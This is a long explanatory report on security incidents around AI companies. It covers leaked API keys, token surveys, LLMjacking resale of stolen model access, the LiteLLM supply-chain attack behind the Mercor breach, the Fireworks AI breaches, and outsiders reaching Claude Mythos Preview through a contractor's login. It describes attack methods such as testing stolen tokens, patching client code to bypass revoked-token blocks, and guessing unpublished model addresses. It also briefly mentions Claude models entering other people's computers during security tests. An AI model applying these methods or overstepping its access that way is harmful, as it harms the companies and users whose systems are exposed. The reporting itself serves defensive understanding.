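A member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in code on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, so GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The team asked GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug bounty programme, which takes reports of security flaws from outsiders. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

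GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. They included an unreleased model called grok-2.5V, a research version of it, and models named "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. The SpaceX model's name supports this, but nobody reported extracting SpaceX data from it.

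The second key was exposed by someone outside xAI. On 13 July Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script that contained it, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest four days old. The article does not specify how many were unreleased. Caturegli emailed Elez and the code was soon removed, but the key still worked when the article appeared. Deleting the code doesn't disable the key, so anyone who has copied the key can keep using it until the company that issued it cancels it.

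KrebsOnSecurity's July article calls the person behind the first leak "another DOGE employee". Its May article, which covers that leak in more detail, identifies the person as an xAI employee and is probably right.

Both keys gave access to the models but not to their weights. Such access can still do damage. A competitor could try out unreleased models, and Caturegli warned that models trained on a company's private data might reveal some of it in their answers. GitGuardian's marketing chief suggested that an attacker could also "tweak" a model, but neither article gives evidence that the keys allowed that.

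### How many keys are out there

Several security companies have tried to count such keys. All of them sell security products or services and benefit from alarming results, so their descriptions of the problem deserve some suspicion. Their counts are more reliable, because whether a key works is a matter of fact.

The oldest of these surveys is from November 2023, when the Israeli company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens. These tokens are easy to search for because they start with the same few characters. GitHub displayed only the first 100 of about 2,400 matches, so Lasso ran many narrower searches, each for tokens that began with a particular pair of letters. It then tested every token with Hugging Face's "whoami" function, which reports who owns the token, which organisations the owner belongs to and what the token allows (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace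 API Tokens were exposed*).

Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave it some access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. About 39% of the tokens (655) could write as well as read, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account. To prove that it had write access, Lasso created a model page called "test" in the account from which Meta distributed its Llama models. A thief would have gained little by copying Llama 2, which anybody could already get from Meta, but could have replaced files that other people were downloading millions of times. Lasso could also have altered 14 popular datasets and so tampered with the training of other people's models.

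Lasso also reported that it could have taken more than 10,000 private models, and it downloaded one of Microsoft's to confirm this. It used a type of token that Hugging Face had officially retired. Hugging Face had removed these tokens' write access, and its own software blocked logins with them, but Lasso changed a few lines of that software and found that the tokens could still read private files. Hugging Face closed the gap after Lasso reported it. Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day they learned of the exposure.

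This survey covered one type of token, regardless of who owned it, so it can't show what share of AI companies had a leak. In 2025, Wiz tried to measure that share among the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the rest had leaked at least one working secret. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy. Wiz did not give the exact number of companies, but 65% of slightly fewer than 50 is about 30.

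Wiz searched more thoroughly than Lasso had. An ordinary GitHub search covers mainly the current version of the code, but GitHub also keeps old versions, which may still contain a key that a developer deleted years ago. Wiz searched these old versions, as well as deleted forks and the logs of automated jobs. It also searched the personal accounts of people who seemed to work for the companies, which is how it found a leak at a company with no public code and only 14 members listed on GitHub. It found no leak at another company that had 60 public repositories.

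Wiz counted only "verified" secrets but did not describe in its report how it verified them. The 65% figure counts a company that exposed a trial key to a minor service the same as one that exposed its customers' data. Wiz named LangChain and ElevenLabs, which fixed their leaks promptly, but left most of the companies anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of the laboratories that train the most capable models was among them. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no answer, so some of those keys may have kept working.

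A newer search, by Truffle Security in February 2026, found Google keys that had gained access to the company's AI models after their owners published them. Website owners have for years put Google keys in the public code of their pages, for example to display a map. Google treated these keys as little more than billing labels, and developers came to regard them as safe to share. But when a customer turns on the Gemini API, which gives access to Google's AI models, existing keys in the same cloud project can start to work for Gemini too, without any warning. Truffle Security found 2,863 live keys of this kind on public websites, including one on a site associated with Google, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026).

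A stranger with one of these keys could use Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the owner had uploaded to it. Google at first considered this behaviour intended, but later worked with Truffle Security on the problem and began blocking attempts to reach Gemini with leaked keys. Another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. The Hacker News does not report how many of those keys worked for Gemini, so the figure cannot be compared with Truffle Security's.

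The problem Truffle Security found is hard for a company to catch in its own reviews. An employee who checked the website in 2022 would have been right to conclude that the key was harmless. The key became dangerous when a colleague turned on Gemini, perhaps years later and for an unrelated project.

These surveys could not cover keys in private code, internal chat or contractors' computers, so the true number of unsecured credentials is higher than they suggest. They also missed any key that its owner had cancelled before the researchers tested it, so they don't measure how many keys were exposed for a few days and then withdrawn. A few days may be long enough for a criminal who scans GitHub continuously to find and use a key.

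### What criminals do with the keys

Criminals mostly use stolen keys to run models, or sell that access to others, while the owner pays. This is a form of LLMjacking, which the security company Sysdig defines as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or systems left open to the internet. Sysdig researchers coined the term in May 2024, according to *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, an article on the Polish business site Infor.pl. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google's threat intelligence group, told the site that Google had seen only a few cases at the start of 2026 but that a whole criminal ecosystem was now emerging.

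Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, published a report on the trade in stolen AI access on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes how one group breaks into companies and takes the keys, while another runs an "LLM mixer", a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, for which a legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250.

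A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. The victim's bill was nearly $1 million, roughly what 16,000 subscribers would have paid Jet Night for a month. The intruder who stole METR's key took three weeks to use about $600,000 of model time. A thief who resells access can therefore do most of the financial damage overnight, before anyone checks the bill.

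One group collected keys from public GitHub pages and tested each with a request too small to set off the owner's alerts. Lasso ran a similar test with "whoami", and the owner would have trouble telling the two apart. More often the criminals began with a stolen credential for a company's cloud account, such as a service account key. In several of Mandiant's cases the victim was not using the cloud provider's AI services and the intruders turned them on, so a company can lose money to LLMjacking even if it has no AI project.

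Some of the intruders created their own credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a group Google calls UNC6993 tried to generate additional API keys inside its victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around usage limits. Cancelling the stolen credential does not shut out an intruder who has created others, as with the applications that Midnight Blizzard created at Microsoft.

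Mandiant's figures come from companies attacked badly enough to call for help, so they are poor evidence of what a typical stolen key costs its owner. Prices on criminal forums are a better sign of demand. Infor.pl, citing an earlier Google study, reported that the average price of an AI service account on these forums more than doubled in 2026. But Google also found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. At that discount, a $200 subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account.

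Symantec, another security company, found similar demand when it set up a decoy in summer 2026 that looked like an unprotected AI model. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from outsiders, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were attempts to find models, log in with stolen API keys or read settings files. One attacker sent complete instructions for an automated attack, expecting the model to plan and carry it out. Symantec lists hastily built internal test systems among the targets of such attackers. Using other people's models saves attackers money, keeps them anonymous and avoids the risk of a provider closing their own accounts.

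### When a leaked key exposes weights

A leaked key directly exposes weights only if it gives access to the storage that holds the weight files. The xAI and Gemini keys did not, but a Hugging Face token or an Azure storage link can. The key must also still be valid, work from the thief's computer, and include permission to read private files. Encryption may not stop the thief, because many storage services automatically decrypt files for anyone with a valid credential.

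Lasso's download of a private Microsoft model met all of these conditions. A Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted fork seems to have met them too. It gave access to about 1,000 private models at one of the AI 50 companies. Wiz also found that the same company's employees had keys exposed for Weights & Biases, a service that researchers use to record their training runs, and that these keys revealed the training data for many private models.

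The surveys give only a rough idea of how common such keys are. Lasso did not report how many of its 1,681 tokens gave access to the 10,000 private models, and a handful from large organisations could have opened most of them. Wiz described one company with exposed models, out of about 30 with leaks, but this was an example rather than a full count, so there may have been others.

Neither Lasso nor Wiz reported that any of these was a frontier model. On Hugging Face, "private" means only that the owner has not published the model. A company with 1,000 private models there has probably made most of them by fine-tuning smaller models for experiments or particular customers. Losing those could still hurt the company, but it would be very different from losing the weights of a model like GPT-4. We can learn nothing from the exposed tokens about models that a laboratory keeps entirely on its own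 servers.

Spies have more interest in the weights than people who resell model access do. In one report, Google wrote that it had not observed sophisticated, often state-sponsored groups attacking frontier models directly, but had seen private companies make frequent attempts at distillation. Google's report of 8 September 2026, however, described state-backed spies and data thieves who go after companies' own AI models and training data, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

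A key can also lead to weights indirectly, by letting an intruder into a cloud account that holds other credentials. In one Mandiant case that @IT retells, a developer accidentally exposed a GitHub access token, and an intruder used it to get into the company's Google Cloud environment. The intruder created a service account with editing rights and copied its key so they could return. They also searched the company's databases for more passwords and API keys, ran an AI system on the company's data, and asked Google for a larger quota of graphics chips.

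@IT does not mention any theft of weights in this case, and the intruder seems to have wanted mainly computing power and data. But someone looking for weights could have started the same way. An account with editing rights can often read much of what is stored in the same cloud project, so the intruder could probably have reached any weights the company kept there. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, has linked its own breaches in October 2026 to this wave of attacks.

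## Training data taken from suppliers: Mercor and Fireworks AI

An AI company can remove every key from its own code and still lose data, because other companies create, store or process much of its training material. Two of these suppliers reported breaches in 2026. Mercor, which hires people to write and check training data for leading laboratories, confirmed one in March. Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies, had two in October.

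### What Mercor does for laboratories

Laboratories first train a language model on a huge amount of existing text, then improve it with examples people make for that purpose. A doctor might write a good answer to a medical question, or a programmer might set a task and write the tests a correct solution must pass. Mercor, a San Francisco company worth about $10 billion, finds, vets and pays the experts who do this work. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* (2026).

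A company in this business needs information about its experts, such as identity details and payment records. How much it holds about the laboratories depends on where the experts work. If they use a laboratory's own software, the supplier may have little more than their names and hours. If they use the supplier's platform, it will also have the instructions, tasks and finished answers. The instructions can be as sensitive as the answers. For example, a sudden request for 300 tax accountants to write difficult problems reveals that the laboratory wants its next model to be good at tax.

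### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The data theft at Mercor began with TeamPCP, a criminal group that appeared in late 2025 and specialises in supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that victims then install. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes the method as a cycle. The group hides malware in a programming tool, and the malware steals credentials from the developers who install it. Some of those developers publish their own tools, and the group can use the stolen credentials to infect those too.

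On 19 March 2026 the intruders compromised Trivy, a program that companies use to scan their software for security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but did not cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua thinks the intruders may have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

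TeamPCP got the token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM through Trivy, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* (2026). LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface, so it often has access to several companies' API keys. On 24 March the group uploaded two infected versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download libraries.

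LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. The malware in both versions ran as soon as a program loaded the library. The later version also installed a file that started the malware whenever anyone ran Python on the machine, even if they weren't using LiteLLM. The malware gathered cloud tokens, settings files, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to remote machines. It then encrypted the stolen data and sent it to the attackers. Where a company managed machines together as a cluster, the malware tried to spread to all of them.

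The attackers put the malicious code only in the copies of LiteLLM on PyPI, so developers who read the source code on GitHub before installing it would have found nothing wrong. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware badly disrupted his computer.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

On 31 March, a week after the upload, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had led to a security incident at the company. It was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by TeamPCP's campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). A spokesperson called Mercor "one of thousands of companies" affected and said it had moved promptly to contain the incident. teiss reported that Mercor did not confirm whether anyone had obtained or misused customers' or contractors' data.

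Most of what outsiders know about the loss comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group, which claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data and offered it for auction. The group said 939 gigabytes of this was source code, and it also listed database records. According to Fortune (2026), samples on the group's website included what looked like Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors.

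The samples make it likely that somebody copied real files from Mercor, but they do not establish the claimed total of four terabytes. Nobody had independently verified that figure when teiss reported on it, and an extortion group has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The figure is also a poor measure of how much training data was taken. Fortune equates one terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so a company that records its interviews could fill most of four terabytes with the recordings.

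Press reports blame both TeamPCP and Lapsus$ for the breach. The two attributions are compatible, because TeamPCP planted the malware that stole credentials and Lapsus$ claimed the data. It is less clear how the malware led to the data theft. ThreatCluster's *Mercor Cyberattack Linked to LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the attackers got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that joins a company's machines into a private network. That would fit malware designed to collect credentials, but ThreatCluster was summarising another outlet's article and hedged the claim.

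TeamPCP may have sold or given the credential to Lapsus$. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) found that other groups were using credentials stolen in such campaigns months after the theft. Google reported that a group it tracks as UNC6780, whose attacks closely resemble TeamPCP's, sells stolen AI credentials to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026).

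TeamPCP did deal with outsiders. A Google analyst spent some time in its private chat after one of Google's false identities befriended a hacker whom the group later recruited. About a dozen core members used the chat, according to 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, which retells an Ars Technica article. In April another extortion gang, ShinyHunters, fell out with TeamPCP over money and passed its chat logs to the police. None of this proves a deal over Mercor's data, but it makes one easy to imagine.

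In August, Australian police charged two men they allege were "principal participants" in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

### Which laboratories lost anything

The evidence is weakest on whether laboratories' training data was stolen, which is the question that matters most to them. The website AI Productivity lists customers' training datasets and details of their confidential projects among the stolen material, but attributes this to unnamed reports. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* goes further, claiming in its title that the breach exposed OpenAI's and Meta's training pipeline. Both are minor sources for such a serious claim. The samples that Fortune describes are messages, tickets and videos, not a laboratory's dataset, and a laboratory could have been a client of Mercor without having anything in the stolen files.

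The thieves may still have got some of the laboratories' material. Staff at a supplier discuss clients' projects in chat and file tickets when a task goes wrong, so the messages alone could reveal what a laboratory was working on. A few weeks later, outsiders reportedly used information from the Mercor breach to help find a restricted Anthropic model. Mercor faces class-action lawsuits over the breach.

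### Fireworks AI and the secrets in evaluation jobs

Fireworks AI serves more than 10,000 business customers, mostly with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers can send requests to a model on Fireworks' machines or supply data for Fireworks to train a custom version. Fireworks therefore handles customers' datasets and the weights of their custom models, as well as credentials for their other systems.

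On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing an employee's internal credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026). Fireworks published a security bulletin three days later, when it knew only that the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts.

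Engineers often store secrets in environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it runs. This keeps the secrets out of the code and prevents the kind of leak that security companies find on GitHub, but anyone who can read a job's settings can also read its secrets. An evaluation job, which tests how well a model performs, might need a key to fetch the test questions or to have another company's model grade the answers.

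The bulletin first stated that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. An update on 9 November withdrew much of that assurance, stating that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Microsoft's early assurance about its source code also became outdated. Three days into an investigation, a company may report "no evidence" because it has had little time to look.

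The ride-hailing company Uber was one of the customers. It notified 149,346 people that the thieves had taken drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

Uber had kept this data in a cloud storage area that it set up specifically for Fireworks' work and that its own security team oversaw. The intruders got in with Fireworks' credentials. Uber had switched on alerts for the area, but according to its legal filing, none went off because the intruders used valid credentials and data flows that the compromise of Fireworks' system had made possible. Keeping the area separate limited the damage, since the credentials opened none of Uber's other systems.

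ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* dates the attack on Uber's data to 7 October. If that is right, the intruders could still use Fireworks' credentials a day after Fireworks first noticed the intruders. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. According to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Uber established on 13 October that the intruders had reached drivers' personal information.

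Fireworks later replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unneeded elevated privileges, and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials. Those steps suggest that over-privileged accounts were part of the problem, but they do not show which account the intruder used or how the credentials were stolen.

### An intruder's program on development machines

The second incident began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran what Fireworks calls an "unauthorized workload", meaning a program or computing job of their own. This "led to additional customer data impact", according to the bulletin quoted by Greig.

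Fireworks does not explain in that passage what the program did. But a program on a development machine can usually read whatever its user can read, including any saved credentials, so an intruder who can start one may not need another password. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), sources told Bloomberg that the attackers reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Greig reports that the material taken included billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

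Fireworks detected and stopped the attack the same day, far faster than Microsoft noticed the intruders in its email, but not in time to protect its customers' files. A program can copy tens of thousands of documents in minutes, whereas a person needs weeks to get the full benefit of reading executives' email.

Fireworks contacted the productivity company Notion on 2 November. Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort customers' AI queries into categories for a feature called Insights. At first the companies believed the intruders had taken only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and by 8 November the companies had a final list, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

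The records were transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI and came from fewer than 1% of workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their documents. Most had no author's name or workspace number attached. The transcripts contained everything users had typed, so anyone who had pasted a password into the chat had to replace it. Notion had cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files there on 3 November, which prevented further losses but could not recover the copies already taken.

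The timing suggests that Notion's data was lost in the attack of 24 October, because Fireworks had notified the customers it knew were affected by the first incident by 9 October. If so, this is another case in which people were reassured by the word "test". Microsoft's test tenant held little of value but had access to the corporate mail, while in this case development machines apparently held real conversations that the companies had thought were made up.

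### Whether any model weights were among the losses

The attackers took some model weights. ITPro quotes the bulletin as listing "incomplete model weights and datasets" for a limited number of customers. Press accounts differ on which incident this was. The update quoted by TechRadar ties the incomplete models to the early October intrusion, while the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia mentions weights in its account of the later attack. The earlier date is more likely because TechRadar quotes the bulletin directly.

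The harm depends on what "incomplete" means. If the intruders took checkpoints from an unfinished training run, the models may have worked nearly as well as the final versions. If they got only some of each model's files, the copies may be useless. UNN calls the models "partially created", which favours the first reading, but that is a news agency's paraphrase.

Fireworks mainly works with open models, so the stolen weights were probably customised versions of models that anyone can download. As with NovelAI, a thief would have gained the extra training, which can be valuable to a competitor of the customer that paid for it. That is not the theft of a closed frontier model, and nobody has reported that Fireworks held a leading laboratory's weights. The best-known customers to come forward, Uber, Notion and the programming company Cursor, all described losses of data.

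### Cursor's training data and the keys inside it

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of past agent sessions. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the records, mostly from 2025, came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which left Cursor free to train on their data. The records involved less than 0.05% of users.

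The key allowed its holder to read the files but not change them, so an intruder could not have used it to tamper with the training data. But a record of a programming session contains whatever the agent saw or the user typed, which sometimes includes a password or an API key, and Cursor had not removed all of these. The thief found working credentials in the records and used them to get into online services where Cursor kept old code, some customer support data, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

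The intruder also obtained a credential that could publish to Cursor's extension marketplace. On 29 October, after Cursor had noticed odd activity and cancelled Fireworks' key, the intruder used this credential to replace Anthropic's official Claude Code extension with an altered copy. The copy tried to install an SSH key that would let the attackers log in to users' computers. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). Bugs in the malware kept it from working on many Windows and Mac computers.

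As at Microsoft, closing the first point of entry did not stop the intruder, who already held other credentials. The leaked API credentials affected less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but even one could do harm if it gave access to something important. Cursor reported that its production systems and customers' code repositories were untouched.

### Two suppliers with different thieves

At both suppliers, the intruders got data that belonged to other companies without breaking into those companies' main networks, so even a laboratory or customer with excellent security would have been exposed. Suppliers also concentrate the risk. Mercor works for several competing laboratories, and a thief in its systems might learn all their plans at once.

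Mercor's attackers made detailed claims, but the company confirmed little. Fireworks and its customers described the losses by category, and Whittaker reported in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* that no known criminal group had claimed the theft. The thieves' business models may explain the difference. Lapsus$ makes money by frightening a victim or attracting a buyer, so it needs publicity. Fireworks believes its first intruders wanted keys to resell access to AI models, and a reseller benefits if the victim doesn't notice the theft.

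If Fireworks is right, the thieves may have copied the datasets and incomplete models only because they happened to have access to them. In that case, a supplier's training data can be at risk even from criminals who are not looking for it.

Fireworks was also one of many targets. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The public reports describe repeated attacks on environment variables. Wiz found no single flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to one group. Someone tested each of the two stolen keys it traced within 30 minutes of the theft, so a supplier that waits a few days to warn its customers gives the thieves days to use the keys.

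### What training data is worth to a thief

Expert-written data is expensive, so a competitor might want a stolen copy. A hypothetical order of 50,000 tasks, each taking an expert two hours at $80 an hour, would cost $8 million before the supplier's fee. After Wiz researchers broke into three AI hosting services to study their security, one of the researchers, Hillai Ben-Sasson, said the models, datasets and code they reached could "go for millions of dollars", according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). He was speaking for a company that sells cloud security and did not point to an actual sale.

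A thief can also extort money from the owner by threatening to publish the data. Google saw several such attempts in the second quarter of 2026, by attackers who had stolen companies' models, prompts, source code and AI research. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims included healthcare, pharmaceutical, media and technology companies.

Publishing the data does harm even if nobody sets out to train on it. When test questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training. The laboratory then can no longer tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory, and would have to pay for new questions.

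Someone who steals training data can't run it as they could a model's weights. They still need a base model, a lot of computing power and people who know how to train with the data, and the resulting model may be much worse than the original. Even a complete set of Mercor's expert answers for a frontier model would be only part of what went into training it. Stolen training data is therefore much less useful to an ordinary criminal than a working API key, and less dangerous than weights in the hands of someone who wants the model's most harmful abilities.

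However, stolen data can stay useful for longer than stolen weights. A stolen model falls behind as newer ones come out, but good examples can improve one model after another, and the owner cannot revoke them. The data may also contain things that the weights do not, such as driving licences or the passwords in Cursor's session records, although the owner can cancel the passwords.

Expert-written training data is also much easier to smuggle out than model weights. If each of the 50,000 tasks in the example is 10,000 characters long, the whole order is about 500 megabytes. If a network limited outbound data to one gigabyte a day, a thief could copy the order in 12 hours, while two terabytes of weights would take about five and a half years.

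## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026 a few AI enthusiasts reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public because it was skilled at hacking. One of them had a working login from a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and details from the Mercor breach helped the group guess where to find Mythos Preview. They could send requests to the model and read its answers. Nobody has reported that they obtained its weights.

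### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic described it as able to "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A criminal with access to the model could exploit such flaws before anyone repaired them. Anthropic therefore gave it to software makers first, to test their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

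Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly also had access, according to SiliconANGLE.

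Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims only in part. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not reveal how often the model raised false alarms, and a model that raises thousands of them still needs experts to sort through its results. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that older models can also find many of the same bugs, though more slowly. But it also reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, so at least some of its findings were real.

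Anthropic was relying heavily on its choice of users. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, each new organisation had to meet its security requirements, and that it promised not to release the model widely until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse. Because those safeguards weren't finished, Anthropic had more reason to ensure that only the people it chose could log in.

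### What Bloomberg's source described

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. That person also provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that somebody in the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how they got access, when they started or what else they did with it.

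Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the report at greater length. The source said the group belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies have left public. One person already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg chose not to name. The group then made an educated guess at the model's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the Mercor breach, which Mercor had confirmed a week before the announcement, had revealed details of that format.

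Bloomberg's wording suggests that its source was the person with the contractor's permissions. If so, the account of the login and the guess is first-hand, but the source had a strong motive to make the group look harmless. The source said that its members wanted to play with new models and had not asked Mythos for help with anything related to cybersecurity. They tried to avoid detection by having it do things like build simple websites, so they presumably knew that they didn't have permission.

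The source also claimed that the group had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". Bloomberg's published extracts contain no separate evidence for this. If true, it would suggest that the contractor's account had far too much access in general, since a settings mistake on one new model would not explain access to the others.

It isn't clear how the other members got in. SiliconANGLE reported that the group used the worker's credentials, while Tom's Hardware reported that the worker got in first and then gave colleagues access. The members could have shared a login, or the worker could have passed their requests to the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access when the story appeared.

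### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models. It had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. In these statements, Anthropic did not confirm the details of the source's account or say whether it had cut off the group's access.

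A vendor environment is a system through which a supplier's staff work with a laboratory's models or data. It might be a website where evaluators type questions and grade the answers, or a group of cloud machines running test software. The vendor often decides who gets an account, and the laboratory has to let requests from the environment through to its models. An outsider who gets into the environment can therefore use the model by the same route as the vendor's staff, without breaking into the laboratory's network.

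Anthropic's assurance is therefore compatible with the group having used Mythos for two weeks. It covers whether the group got further, for example to machines that hold business records or weights. Anthropic gave the assurance at the start of an investigation, and early assurances from Microsoft and Fireworks had not lasted.

Neither Anthropic nor the vendor appears to have published the results of an investigation, and no regulator is known to have made a finding, so the only public account of most of what happened in April still comes from Bloomberg's source. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) lists the case in a public database of AI incidents, but the summary is AI-generated and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, responds to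 later incidents in which Claude models got into other people's computers during security tests. Anthropic warned investors in general terms in its October IPO filing that outsiders or its own staff might gain unauthorised access to its data and models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### A valid login and a guessable address

If the source is right, the login worked as intended, because the contractor's worker was a real user with a real account. The mistake came at the next step, authorisation, when a server accepted a request for Mythos from an account set up for evaluating other models.

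The vendor may instead have been assigned to evaluate Mythos, and the worker may have been allowed to use it. This fits the story less well than the first explanation, because someone with that assignment would have been told where the model was and would not have needed to guess. If it is what happened, the worker's offence was letting friends in, and a check on the worker's permissions would not have stopped it.

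The group's guess suggests that the unpublished address was part of the protection. An address that follows a pattern is easy to guess. Suppose, for example, that a company's addresses consist of the model's name and a release date. Once the model is announced, its name is public. Someone who tries five spellings of the name with each of the last 60 dates has 300 addresses to test, which takes five minutes at one a second. A long random address would be practically impossible to guess, but anyone who learned it could still get in, as with Microsoft's storage link.

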